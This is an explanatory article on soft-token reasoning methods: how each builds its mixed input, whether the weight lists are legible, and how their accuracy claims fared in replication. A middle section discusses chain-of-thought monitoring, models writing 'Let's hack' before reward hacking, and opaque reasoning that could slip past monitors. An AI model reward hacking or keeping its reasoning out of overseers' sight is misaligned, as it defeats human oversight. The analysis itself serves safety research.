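# Soft tokens: can reasoning over mixtures of word embeddings be read?

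## What is a soft token, and why does it matter whether it can be read?

A soft token is a blend of several words that a language model takes as its next input while reasoning, in place of the usual single word. The blend is an average of the vectors that represent those words in the model, weighted roughly by the probability the model gave each word. Two methods from 2025, Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs, applied the idea to existing models without retraining them.

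Every soft token comes with a list of words and weights that anyone running the model can print. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) call the resulting reasoning "highly interpretable and readable", based on a qualitative look at outputs. If they are right, soft tokens would be unusual because people could still follow the reasoning even though it isn't ordinary text. Whether people can follow it depends on what happens to the mixture inside the model and how much a reader can learn from the list.

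### From one word to a mixture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model represents each token as a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. The embedding matrix $E$ has one row for each token's embedding. To take in token number $k$, the model looks up row $k$, written $e_k$.

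The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, the hidden state, at every position. After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding matrix $U$, converts the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the next-token distribution, the probabilities the model gives each token of coming next.

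The software that runs the model then picks the next token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends that token to the text and has the model compute again. In chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write out its intermediate steps until it produces a marker that ends the thinking, and then it writes an answer with those steps still in its input. Discrete reasoning is a convenient name for this, because one definite token goes back into the model at each step.

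Feeding only the sampled token back into the model discards much of the information in its next-token distribution. As a simplified example, suppose a model solving a word problem has just written "Next we should" and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "add", 0.3 to "multiply" and 0.2 to "divide". If "add" is sampled, the next step receives the embedding of "add", exactly as it would if "add" had had a probability of 0.99. Later positions can still draw on some of the hidden states behind that distribution, but the input no longer includes the probabilities of "multiply" and "divide".

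A soft token keeps them. In place of one embedding, the model receives the weighted average

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{k} w_k\, e_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where the $w_k$ are the mixture weights. Here that is half the embedding of "add", plus 0.3 times that of "multiply", plus 0.2 times that of "divide". If embeddings had only two coordinates, and these three were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the soft token would enter the model as $(0.3, 0.3)$. That vector is all the model gets as input at that position. The three words and their weights do not travel alongside it.

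Zhang and colleagues call the list of probabilities itself a "concept token". The token with the largest weight, here "add", is the top-1 token, and the top-1 tokens from successive steps form the top-1 text. This text is the easiest part of a soft reasoning run to print and to mistake for the whole run.

The three toy embeddings are the corners of a triangle, and every mixture of them lies inside the triangle or on its edge. With a full vocabulary, the equivalent of the triangle is the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages, in thousands of dimensions. A soft token can lie anywhere in this hull, while discrete reasoning uses only the token embeddings themselves. A vector outside the hull, such as $(0,2)$ in the toy example, is called off-vocabulary because no mixture of tokens produces it.

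Mixtures are attractive because the model doesn't have to commit early. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that keeps the whole distribution can explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, while sampling would limit it to one. This is usually called superposition, meaning that one state carries several candidate continuations at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) distinguish "forced" superposition, which a method builds into the input by mixing embeddings, from "learned" superposition, which emerges when training rewards a model for exploring several paths. The layers above the input may or may not preserve a forced mixture.

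### Between written reasoning and hidden states

Before soft tokens, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had already moved reasoning out of plain text by bypassing the vocabulary entirely. Their method, Coconut, switches a model between a language mode and a latent mode. A marker after the question starts the latent mode, in which the last layer's hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next, without a softmax, a choice of token or a lookup in the embedding matrix. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker ends the latent mode and the model returns to writing text. Models have to learn this, so training starts from ordinary written solutions and proceeds in stages. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ hidden-state steps replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is a number set in advance. The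 training objective scores only the text after the hidden-state steps, so it trains the hidden states to help predict that text, not to restate the words they replaced.

Hao and colleagues are plain about the consequence for readers: the latent thought "is not intended to be mapped back to language space".

Soft tokens fall between this hidden-state reasoning and written reasoning. The model takes in a vector that belongs to no single word, as in Coconut, but each step still passes through the vocabulary, as in writing, because the weights come from a next-token distribution. Zhang and colleagues used the distribution for an engineering reason. Small models commonly use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so hidden states and embeddings share a space. Models above about seven billion parameters typically keep two separate matrices, so a hidden state fed back in as input is a poor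 match for the vectors the first layer normally receives. Going through the distribution brings the vector back among the embeddings, which is why Soft Thinking needs no training, but it also means the input can never leave the convex hull of the embeddings. Hidden-state reasoning and soft tokens are both still used as baselines, as in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026).

A reader can still get words from a hidden state. The logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix where the model itself would not. It takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at any layer $\ell$ and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(U h^{(\ell)})$, which ranks the tokens that the state favours. Hao and colleagues note that the same projection can be used to probe Coconut's latent thoughts. Both kinds of reasoning therefore have a readout, a list of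 words and weights obtained from a state. The software builds a soft token from its list, whereas a hidden state's list is computed afterwards, and the softmax will produce such a list for any vector, even a random one.

### Why overseers want to read reasoning

Researchers want readable reasoning largely for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious so that someone can block the action or investigate it. This can work because models that misbehave often write down what they are about to do, in phrases the paper cites such as "Let's hack".

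Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a model must use its chain of thought, and that people can understand it by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. It follows partly from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer computes from its first layer to its last, and information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the token the model writes and then reads. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. Pretraining on human text also gives models a strong tendency to use words much as people do, which makes the chain of thought readable.

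Soft tokens preserve the first half of that property, because long reasoning still has to go through the loop, but they put the second half in doubt. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a mixture of them can carry far more. Ordinary pretraining text also gives a model no examples of what three tenths of "multiply" is supposed to mean. Whether models use the extra capacity is an empirical question.

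Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can be incomplete. A trace can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that models that reason in a continuous space might not need to put anything into words, and they ask whether hybrid designs could keep some of the reasoning visible. Soft tokens are an obvious candidate.

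In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Monitoring models by reading their reasoning may become less reliable. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked, but listed text-based reasoning among the properties that might not last. By December Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, reached a similar conclusion from two proxies: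 how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what their chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The study acknowledges that the proxies are imperfect, but they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

Redwood Research (2026) warns that architectures with opaque recurrence, in which a model passes information to its own later steps in a form people cannot read, could rapidly make monitoring much harder. Coconut's loop fits that description. Soft tokens also pass information to later steps, but researchers dispute whether people can read that information.

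### A readout is not yet legibility

Legibility is how well a readout lets a reader say what the model is working out and predict what it will do next. Even an exact readout can have low legibility.

The list from the word problem, "add" 0.5, "multiply" 0.3 and "divide" 0.2, could mean that the model is weighing three operations, as a reader would naturally conclude. But the later layers may respond to "add" while the other two words have little effect, in which case the list suggests a deliberation that never took place. The exact proportions may also affect later steps in a way that no one would guess from the three words. A list of "the" 0.6 and "a" 0.4 would be just as accurate, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the mathematics from it.

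*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage. Legibility is only whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read may still have full coverage, and text that is easy to follow may have little to do with the final answer. Neither score measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's true internal process. Emmons and colleagues think nobody can yet measure that directly. An overseer of soft tokens needs more than legibility in this narrow sense, because following the words is of little use if they do not help predict anything.

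Their results also show that ordinary text is a high standard to compare soft tokens against. When five reasoning models answered hard benchmark questions correctly, they averaged between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. A language model assigned the scores. The test did not look for deliberate evasion, so the figures describe the default behaviour of models from 2025.

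Prediction is easier to test than understanding because the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how readable a trace looks. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) run a model on the same question with and without a planted hint, which shows whether the hint changed the answer. A monitor that sees only the run with the hint then has to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

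### The measures researchers use

Much of the evidence on soft tokens comes from comparing distributions and vectors using a few standard measures. The figures below use the toy example and natural logarithms.

- Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out a distribution is: zero when one token has all the weight, 1.03 for the three-word mixture, and 1.10 for three words with equal weights.
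- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, measures how poorly a distribution $q$ stands in for a distribution $p$; it is zero only when they match, and it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by averaging the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint; it runs from zero to 0.69, and between the mixture and "add" alone it is 0.22.
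- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths; between the soft token $(0.3, 0.3)$ and the embedding of "add" it is 0.71.

With the logit lens, researchers can apply these measures to a model's intermediate layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, for example, give a model a soft token in one run and only its top-1 token in another, apply the lens at several layers, and compute the KL divergence between the resulting distributions.

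## How do Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs build the next input?

Before Soft Thinking, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) averaged embeddings in *Let Models Speak Ciphers* to let several models debate a question. Normally each debater writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Under their protocol, CIPHER, a debater feeds back a soft token averaged over the whole vocabulary at each step instead of picking a token. Its response is the sequence of these averages, which the other debaters receive directly as vectors in their prompts. Pham and colleagues chose averages because a model trained on text might not cope with vectors outside the convex hull of its embeddings.

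They were relaxed about losing the text, writing that "we do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debates amongst LLMs". But they also called the vectors interpretable, since anyone can search for the token whose embedding is nearest to each one. CIPHER itself uses this search to end a response, which happens when the end-of-text token is nearest to the newest vector, and to turn the vectors into words after the last round so that the answer can be marked. The search gives one word per vector and does not recover the mixture's weights.

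*Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) aimed to suggest several completions to someone typing, using only the compute needed for one. Suppose the software keeps three drafts. It averages the embeddings of their latest tokens, weighting each by the probability of its draft so far, and runs the model once on the average. This gives one next-token distribution for all three drafts. The software then pairs each draft with the three most probable new tokens, scores the nine candidates and keeps the best three.

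The single distribution doesn't show which new token suits which draft, so Shen and colleagues adjust it separately for each draft with n-gram models, which are tables of how often short word sequences occur in a large body of text. The method also requires the model's response to an average of words to be roughly the average of its responses to the separate words. When they compared the two on Llama-2-7B, the mean cosine similarity stayed at 0.6 or above for the first ten steps, which is only moderate agreement, and they settled on drafts of ten tokens.

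After Soft Thinking blends "add" and "multiply", the next distribution may contain continuations of both words in one list. Soft Thinking has no outside record, like those n-gram tables, for matching each continuation to its word. Its runs also last thousands of steps rather than ten.

### Soft Thinking, step by step

In practice, the software of Zhang and colleagues trims the next-token distribution before averaging. One step of thinking goes like this:

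1. The model computes a next-token distribution. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and values below 1 push probability towards the leading tokens. The experiments used 0.6.
2. A top-k filter keeps the 30 most probable tokens. A top-p filter then keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities reach 95%.
3. Of the tokens left, the software keeps the *n* most probable. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 30. The best was 15 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 10 for two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.
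4. It rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one. These are the mixture weights.
5. It averages the corresponding embeddings with those weights, and the model takes the average as its next input.

Thinking stops when the top-1 token is the marker that closes it, and the model then writes its answer in ordinary sampled tokens. Until then, the published procedure averages the marker into the next input like any other token, even if it ranks second with 40% of the weight.

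In the same word problem, suppose the probabilities after temperature scaling are now 0.6 for "add", 0.3 for "multiply" and 0.1 for "divide". The first two words total 90%, which is below the top-p threshold, so the filter keeps all three and Soft Thinking feeds back a 60/30/10 mixture. With the toy embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the mixture is $(0.5, 0.3)$. The software records "add" as the token for this step, although the embedding of "add" never entered the model on its own.

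Inference software normally applies temperature first, so the weights in the list are sharper than the model's raw probabilities. If 60/30/10 had been the raw distribution, a temperature of 0.6 would have turned it into about 73/23/4. If the leading token then has 95% or more, the top-p filter removes all the others, and the "soft" token is just that token's embedding. With two candidates and a temperature of 0.6, a raw probability of about 85% is enough for this to happen. A run of Soft Thinking can therefore contain long stretches of ordinary written reasoning, with mixtures only at the uncertain steps.

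The weights seem to be important for accurate reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues gave the top five tokens equal weights instead, QwQ-32B solved fewer than one problem in ten on the two benchmarks they tried. Model size also seems to matter. In the notes to their released code, they warn of poor results on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and sometimes up to 14 billion. They suspect that a small model's final hidden state lies close to unrelated embeddings, which adds noise to the average. If they are right, the lists from small models should also contain words that have little to do with the problem.

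Nothing in the thinking phase is random, so the same prompt should produce the same mixtures every time. However, according to the notes, differences in numerical precision between devices make some results hard to reproduce.

### Cold Stop

Zhang and colleagues found that long runs of soft tokens, which the models never met in training, can collapse into repetition that goes on until the length limit. Their remedy, Cold Stop, watches the entropy of the distribution at each step:

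- If the entropy is below a threshold $\tau$, a counter goes up by one.
- If it isn't, the counter goes back to zero.
- When the counter reaches a set number of steps, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model starts on its answer.

The paper's thresholds range from 0.01 to 0.2, and its step counts from 128 to 1,024. The released settings use a threshold of 0.01 and 256 steps. The worked example has an entropy of 0.90, so it would reset the counter under any of these thresholds. With only two candidate words, entropy falls below 0.2 once the more likely one has about 95% of the probability, and below 0.01 once it has about 99.87%.

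Under the released settings, Cold Stop acts after 256 consecutive steps in which the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. Such a run is a reasonable sign of a loop, because repeated text is very easy to predict. A long routine calculation could look similar, but a single uncertain step would reset the count.

It is less clear which distribution the entropy comes from. The formula sums over the whole vocabulary, and the published code computes entropy before the cut to the top *n* tokens, but the code excerpt doesn't show whether the top-k and top-p filters have already run by then. The order matters if, for example, one word has a probability of 96% and another has 4%. Before the top-p filter, the entropy is 0.17, which resets the counter at the released threshold. After the filter, only the leading word is left, so the entropy is zero and the step counts towards stopping.

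When Cold Stop triggers, the code overwrites the latest recorded token with the end-of-thinking marker. Someone reading only the text can't tell whether the model produced that marker or Cold Stop inserted it.

### Mixture of Inputs

*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in May 2025, the same month as Soft Thinking. It proposed Mixture of Inputs, which stays closer to ordinary sampling. The software samples and prints a token as usual, then builds the next input from both that token and the distribution it came from. Direct Mixture, a variant close to Soft Thinking that feeds back only the distribution, lowered accuracy in most of the paper's tests.

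Mixture of Inputs estimates the mixture weights by Bayesian inference, using the model's distribution $p$ as the prior and the sampled token as the evidence.

Mixture of Inputs uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_k$ for each token, and its mean gives token $k$ the share $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$. The total $\sum_j \alpha_j$ works like a number of past observations, so when it is larger, new evidence shifts the mean less. If token $k$ appears $c_k$ times in the evidence, the update adds $c_k$ to $\alpha_k$. The counts need not be whole numbers.

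Zhuang and colleagues set the starting belief to

$$\alpha_k = H\,p_k, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. $H$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1. Since the $p_k$ sum to one, the starting belief is worth $H$ observations in total. The sampled token counts as $\beta + 1 - H$ observations, where $\beta$ is a setting that the user chooses. Writing $y_k = 1$ for the sampled token and $y_k = 0$ for all others, the updated mean is

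$$w_k = \frac{H p_k + (\beta + 1 - H)\,y_k}{\beta + 1}.$$

The denominator, $\beta + 1$, is the sum of the two totals, $H$ and $\beta + 1 - H$. The weights $w_k$ then go into the same weighted average of embeddings as before.

Now put the example through it. Let the vocabulary have 150,000 tokens, let $\beta = 1$, and suppose that sampling picks the second word, "multiply". The entropy is 0.898 and $\log 150{,}000$ is 11.92, so $H \approx 0.075$. The model's whole distribution is worth 0.075 observations, and the one sampled token is worth 1.925. The weights come out as

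$$w_{\text{add}} = \frac{0.075 \times 0.6}{2} \approx 0.023, \qquad w_{\text{multiply}} = \frac{0.075 \times 0.3 + 1.925}{2} \approx 0.974, \qquad w_{\text{divide}} = \frac{0.075 \times 0.1}{2} \approx 0.004.$$

Soft Thinking would have fed back a mixture that is 60% "add", but Mixture of Inputs feeds back one that is 97% "multiply", even though the model gave "multiply" half the probability of "add". In the toy coordinates, this input is about $(0.02, 0.97)$, almost exactly the embedding of "multiply".

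The cause is the division by $\log V$. $H$ would reach 1 only if all 150,000 tokens were equally likely, and nothing like that happens in the middle of a sentence. Even nine equally likely words give an $H$ of 0.18. If Zhuang and colleagues had divided by the logarithm of the number of plausible words, three here, $H$ would be 0.82, and "multiply" would get 71% of the weight, "add" 25% and "divide" 4%.

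They describe the formula as moving smoothly from the sampled token when $H$ is near 0 to the full distribution when $H$ is near 1. However, it approaches the full distribution only if $\beta = 0$, which they did not test. At $\beta = 1$, the sampled token keeps at least half the weight however uncertain the model is. They tested values from 1/4 to 8, and in the worked example, going from the lowest to the highest raises the share of "multiply" only from 95.8% to 99.4%. According to PyPI's *Mixture of Inputs (MoI)* page, their software package uses $\beta = 1$ by default, and the recommended range is 0.5 to 2.

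As with Cold Stop, the order of operations isn't entirely clear. The formula for $H$ covers the full vocabulary, and Zhuang and colleagues don't specify whether they apply top-p filtering first. The order makes no difference in this example at a top-p of 95%, since all three words pass the filter. At 80%, another setting they tried, filtering first would remove "divide" and raise "multiply" to 98.2%. In either order, all the other words together get at most $H/(\beta+1)$ of the weight, which is below 4% here.

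The text that Mixture of Inputs prints accounts for almost all of what goes back into the model, at least by weight, so a reader who sees only that text misses a few percent of each input. The printed text of a Soft Thinking run is a much less reliable guide. At the same step the software would print "add", but 40% of the input would belong to other words. The two transcripts look alike, so anyone comparing claims about readability has to know which method produced the text.

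The other words in the mixture carry only a few percent of the weight, but they may have more than a few percent of the effect, and small differences at each of several thousand steps could add up. Mixture of Inputs keeps mixing in these words for the entire generation, including the answer, whereas Soft Thinking switches to ordinary tokens for the answer.

### Making soft tokens random

Soft Thinking gives up the randomness of ordinary sampling. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Soft Thinking's runs resembled greedy decoding. To restore randomness, they tried two ways of drawing a random soft token that still reflects the model's probabilities and doesn't collapse into a single word.

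The first again uses a Dirichlet distribution. Wu and colleagues draw a new list of weights at random from $\mathrm{Dir}(\gamma p)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, whereas Zhuang and colleagues compute a mean, which is always the same for a given distribution and sampled token. Over many draws, the weights average to $p$. At the default of $\gamma = 4$, the weight of "add" in the example would average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

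The problem is that $\gamma$ controls both how random the draws are and how much they mix words. When $\gamma$ is near 1, most draws put nearly all the weight on one word, so the input is random but hardly mixed. At high values, the draws approach $p$, which brings back plain Soft Thinking. Wu and colleagues measured softness by the entropy of the drawn weights and randomness by their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original distribution, and found that with Dirichlet draws, softness fell as randomness rose.

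Their preferred method is the Gumbel-Softmax trick. For each token, the software draws an independent random number $g_k$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail to the right. It adds this to the logarithm of the token's probability and passes the sums through a softmax with its own temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the Cold Stop threshold):

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \log p_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

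Suppose the random draws for "add", "multiply" and "divide" are 0.2, 1.4 and 0.3. Adding them to the log probabilities gives −0.31, 0.20 and −2.00, so "multiply" now scores higher than "add". At Wu and colleagues' default of $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are 26% "add", 73% "multiply" and 1% "divide". Different draws would give a different mixture. Equal draws would give 78% "add", 20% "multiply" and 2% "divide", because a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the distribution even when the noise has no effect.

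Gumbel noise is used because the token with the largest noisy score is an exact sample from $p$. At each step, the top-1 token therefore has the same probabilities as a token from ordinary sampling, so "multiply" has the largest weight in 30% of draws, whatever $\tau$ is. $\tau$ determines only how much weight the other tokens get. A very small $\tau$ leaves one word, and a large one flattens the mixture towards equal weights. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, changing $\tau$ altered the softness while the randomness stayed high, which was not possible with the Dirichlet draws.

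The property extends to the full ranking. Sorting the words by noisy score gives each order the same probability as drawing the words one at a time without replacement, with $p$ renormalized over the remaining words at each draw. In the example, "multiply" comes first with probability 0.3, and "add" then comes ahead of "divide" with probability $0.6/0.7$, so this order occurs about 26% of the time.

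Randomness makes the list harder to interpret. Without added noise, the weights in Soft Thinking are the model's own probabilities after sharpening and trimming. In the Gumbel example, the 73% for "multiply" combines a probability of 30% with a lucky draw, and a reader can't separate the two from the list alone. The list is still an exact record of what the model received, but to show the probability the model originally gave each word, the software would have to save the original distribution too. The same problem affects Soft Thinking as people now run it, since Zhang and colleagues have added both kinds of noise to their code as options.

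### CoTS

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, return to the combination in Mixture of Inputs, a sampled token plus a mixture, but with a different rule for the proportions. The name stands for Competitive Token Selection. Let $e_y$ be the embedding of the sampled token and $s$ the weighted average of the embeddings of the top *k* candidates, built much as in Soft Thinking. The next input is

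$$x = (1-\alpha)\,e_y + \alpha\,s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities. If the leading word is far ahead, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the model receives practically an ordinary token. If the two are level, $\alpha$ reaches its maximum of one half. The sampled token therefore always keeps at least half the weight.

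In the worked example, $\alpha = 0.3/0.9$, or one third. The sampled word, "multiply", gets 66.7% of the weight directly and another 10% through the mixture, for a total of 76.7%. "Add" gets 20% and "divide" gets 3.3%. This is far more mixing than in Mixture of Inputs and far less than in Soft Thinking.

The rules don't always rank in that order, because CoTS depends only on the gap between the top two words, while Mixture of Inputs depends on the spread of the whole distribution. The table shows the sampled word's share of the next input in four situations, calculated from the formulas with $n = 10$ for Soft Thinking, $\beta = 1$ and a vocabulary of 150,000 for Mixture of Inputs, and $k = 9$ for CoTS. Soft Thinking doesn't sample a word, so its column gives the same word's weight in its mixture.

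| Probabilities | Sampled word | Soft Thinking | Mixture of Inputs | CoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | the 30% word | 30.0% | 97.4% | 76.7% |
| Two words at 50% | either | 50.0% | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| Nine equally likely words | any | 11.1% | 91.8% | 55.6% |
| One word at 50%, fifty at 1% | the 50% word | 84.7% | 94.4% | 99.7% |

In the last row, the model gives half its probability to words other than the most likely one. None of those words is close to it in probability, so CoTS treats the step as nearly settled and mixes in less than Mixture of Inputs does.

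Yu and colleagues say it is an advantage not to have to set a threshold or mixing coefficient by hand. But users still have to choose *k*, which was 9 for one of the paper's three models and 3 for the other two.

CoTS also turns mixing off where a blend could do damage. It sets $\alpha$ to zero once the end-of-thinking marker appears, so the model writes its answer from ordinary tokens. It also turns mixing off during the thinking for certain mathematical operators and formatting tokens. At those steps the printed token is the entire input, which helps a reader follow a calculation.

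The amount of mixing in a real run depends on how often two words compete closely. On Qwen3.5-9B, Yu and colleagues measured an average $\alpha$ of 0.042, so the sampled tokens supplied at least 95.8% of the input on average. Some steps may mix much more heavily than this average, and those steps appear to matter, since accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points when Yu and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.042 at every step.

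## Does feeding back mixtures improve reasoning?

If a model reasons no better or worse with mixtures than with single words, the extra words in each list may not affect its reasoning, and studying them would reveal little that ordinary text wouldn't. Accuracy is only a rough test of this, because mixtures could help on some problems and hurt on as many others. Even a clear gain wouldn't make the lists easier to understand. But the case for soft tokens began with accuracy figures that other groups have had trouble reproducing.

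Nearly all the figures come from open models released in 2025 with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The main exception is the CoTS paper, which used smaller models from 2026.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer, $w_k$ the probability that the reasoning begins with token $k$, and $\tilde{e}$ the soft token built from those weights. Then

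$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_k w_k\,P(a\mid q,e_k)\;\approx\;P(a\mid q,\tilde{e}).$$

The sum in the middle runs over every possible first token, and the right-hand side replaces it with a single run on the soft token. If the same step works at every later position, one soft run approximates an exponential number of written chains. The approximation relies on the same assumption about averages as Superposed Decoding.

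Even a perfect approximation would not by itself raise accuracy. The left-hand side is also the distribution of answers that ordinary reasoning gives when one chain is sampled at random, so an answer drawn from it would be correct exactly as often. Any benefit would have to come from favouring the most probable answer, as majority voting over many chains does. Sampling the final answer at a low temperature might partly do this.

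The measured gains were modest. The table gives averages for the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues classify as mathematics and for the three coding benchmarks. The token savings are for correct answers only.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary → soft | Fewer tokens | Coding, ordinary → soft | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84 → 86.32 | 11.6% | 85.70 → 86.18 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32 → 83.03 | 22.4% | 83.23 → 84.13 | 19.1% |
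| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31 → 82.42 | 17.9% | 83.14 → 83.84 | 16.3% |

Nearly two thirds of the largest gain, the 2.48 points for QwQ-32B, comes from AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American high-school competition. The model's score on that set rose from 76.88% to 83.33%, or from about 23 problems to 25. The 76.88% is an average over 16 attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of attempts for Soft Thinking, but its AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, as a single attempt at each would produce.

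They also tried four entropy thresholds and four step counts for Cold Stop, the rule that ends the thinking after a long run of near-certain steps, and reported the best of the 16 combinations. Ordinary reasoning had one fixed setting. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of 16 independent runs scores, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean. If the standard deviation on AIME is 1.5 problems, that is about 2.6 problems, more than the whole gain. These runs weren't independent, because they would be identical until Cold Stop acted, so the advantage from picking the best one was probably smaller.

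Cold Stop also matters more than the mixing. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking scored 83.33% with Cold Stop and 73.33% without it, against 76.88% for ordinary reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the figures were 62.72%, 56.98% and 62.00%. On both, mixtures alone did worse than ordinary reasoning, and adding Cold Stop raised the scores above it. The ablation doesn't include ordinary reasoning with Cold Stop, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later tested this and found that Cold Stop changed nothing on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. So Cold Stop seems to repair a problem that mixing creates.

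### Attempts to reproduce them

Wu and colleagues ran the published Soft Thinking code on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem on the three smallest benchmarks. Plain Soft Thinking had a lower average score than ordinary sampling on all three models. The last two columns show results for Wu and colleagues' randomized versions.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Plain Soft Thinking | Dirichlet | Gumbel-Softmax |
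|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 81.39 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.12 | 83.41 |

Three of these printed averages don't match the eight scores they're based on. The 72.13 should be 71.50, the 83.04 should be 83.63, and the 83.41 should be 84.62. The corrections don't change which methods score higher than sampling.

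Cold Stop could explain part of the conflict, since Wu and colleagues never mention it. Their plain Soft Thinking scores for QwQ-32B, 76.67% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% on LiveCodeBench, are much closer to the original results without Cold Stop than to those with it. The DeepSeek model's results are harder to explain this way. On LiveCodeBench, the original score is 59.50% and Wu and colleagues report 44.80%, so Cold Stop would have to account for almost 15 points. The lower score is close to what both groups got from greedy decoding.

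The sampling baseline for that model may not be a new measurement, since four of its eight scores match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did use a form of Cold Stop when they reran QwQ-32B, and still found no gain. Ordinary reasoning scored 77.29% on AIME 2024 and 97.08% on MATH500, while the better of two Soft Thinking settings on each benchmark scored 76.25% and 96.84%. They call their numbers "similar but not identical" to the original and suspect that numerical precision caused the difference. That seems generous for AIME, where Soft Thinking's score fell from 83.33% to 76.25% and its advantage over ordinary reasoning became a small deficit. A lucky single run, chosen from several settings, would explain the original score at least as well.

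Zhuang and colleagues found larger losses with Direct Mixture, which feeds back the whole distribution. It did worse than sampling in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. QwQ-32B's average fell from 72.86% to 60.96%, although Gemma-3-27B's rose slightly, from 40.09% to 41.36%. The worst results were in programming, where one model dropped from 54.01% to 23.87%. Unlike Soft Thinking, however, Direct Mixture has no Cold Stop, and its description doesn't mention switching to ordinary tokens for the answer. If the model reads its own symbols back as mixtures while writing the final code, large losses in programming are not surprising.

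The results on newer models are mixed. Yu and colleagues used Soft Thinking as a baseline for CoTS and measured averages over six benchmarks:

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Soft Thinking | CoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.73 | 71.82 | 73.86 | 77.72 |
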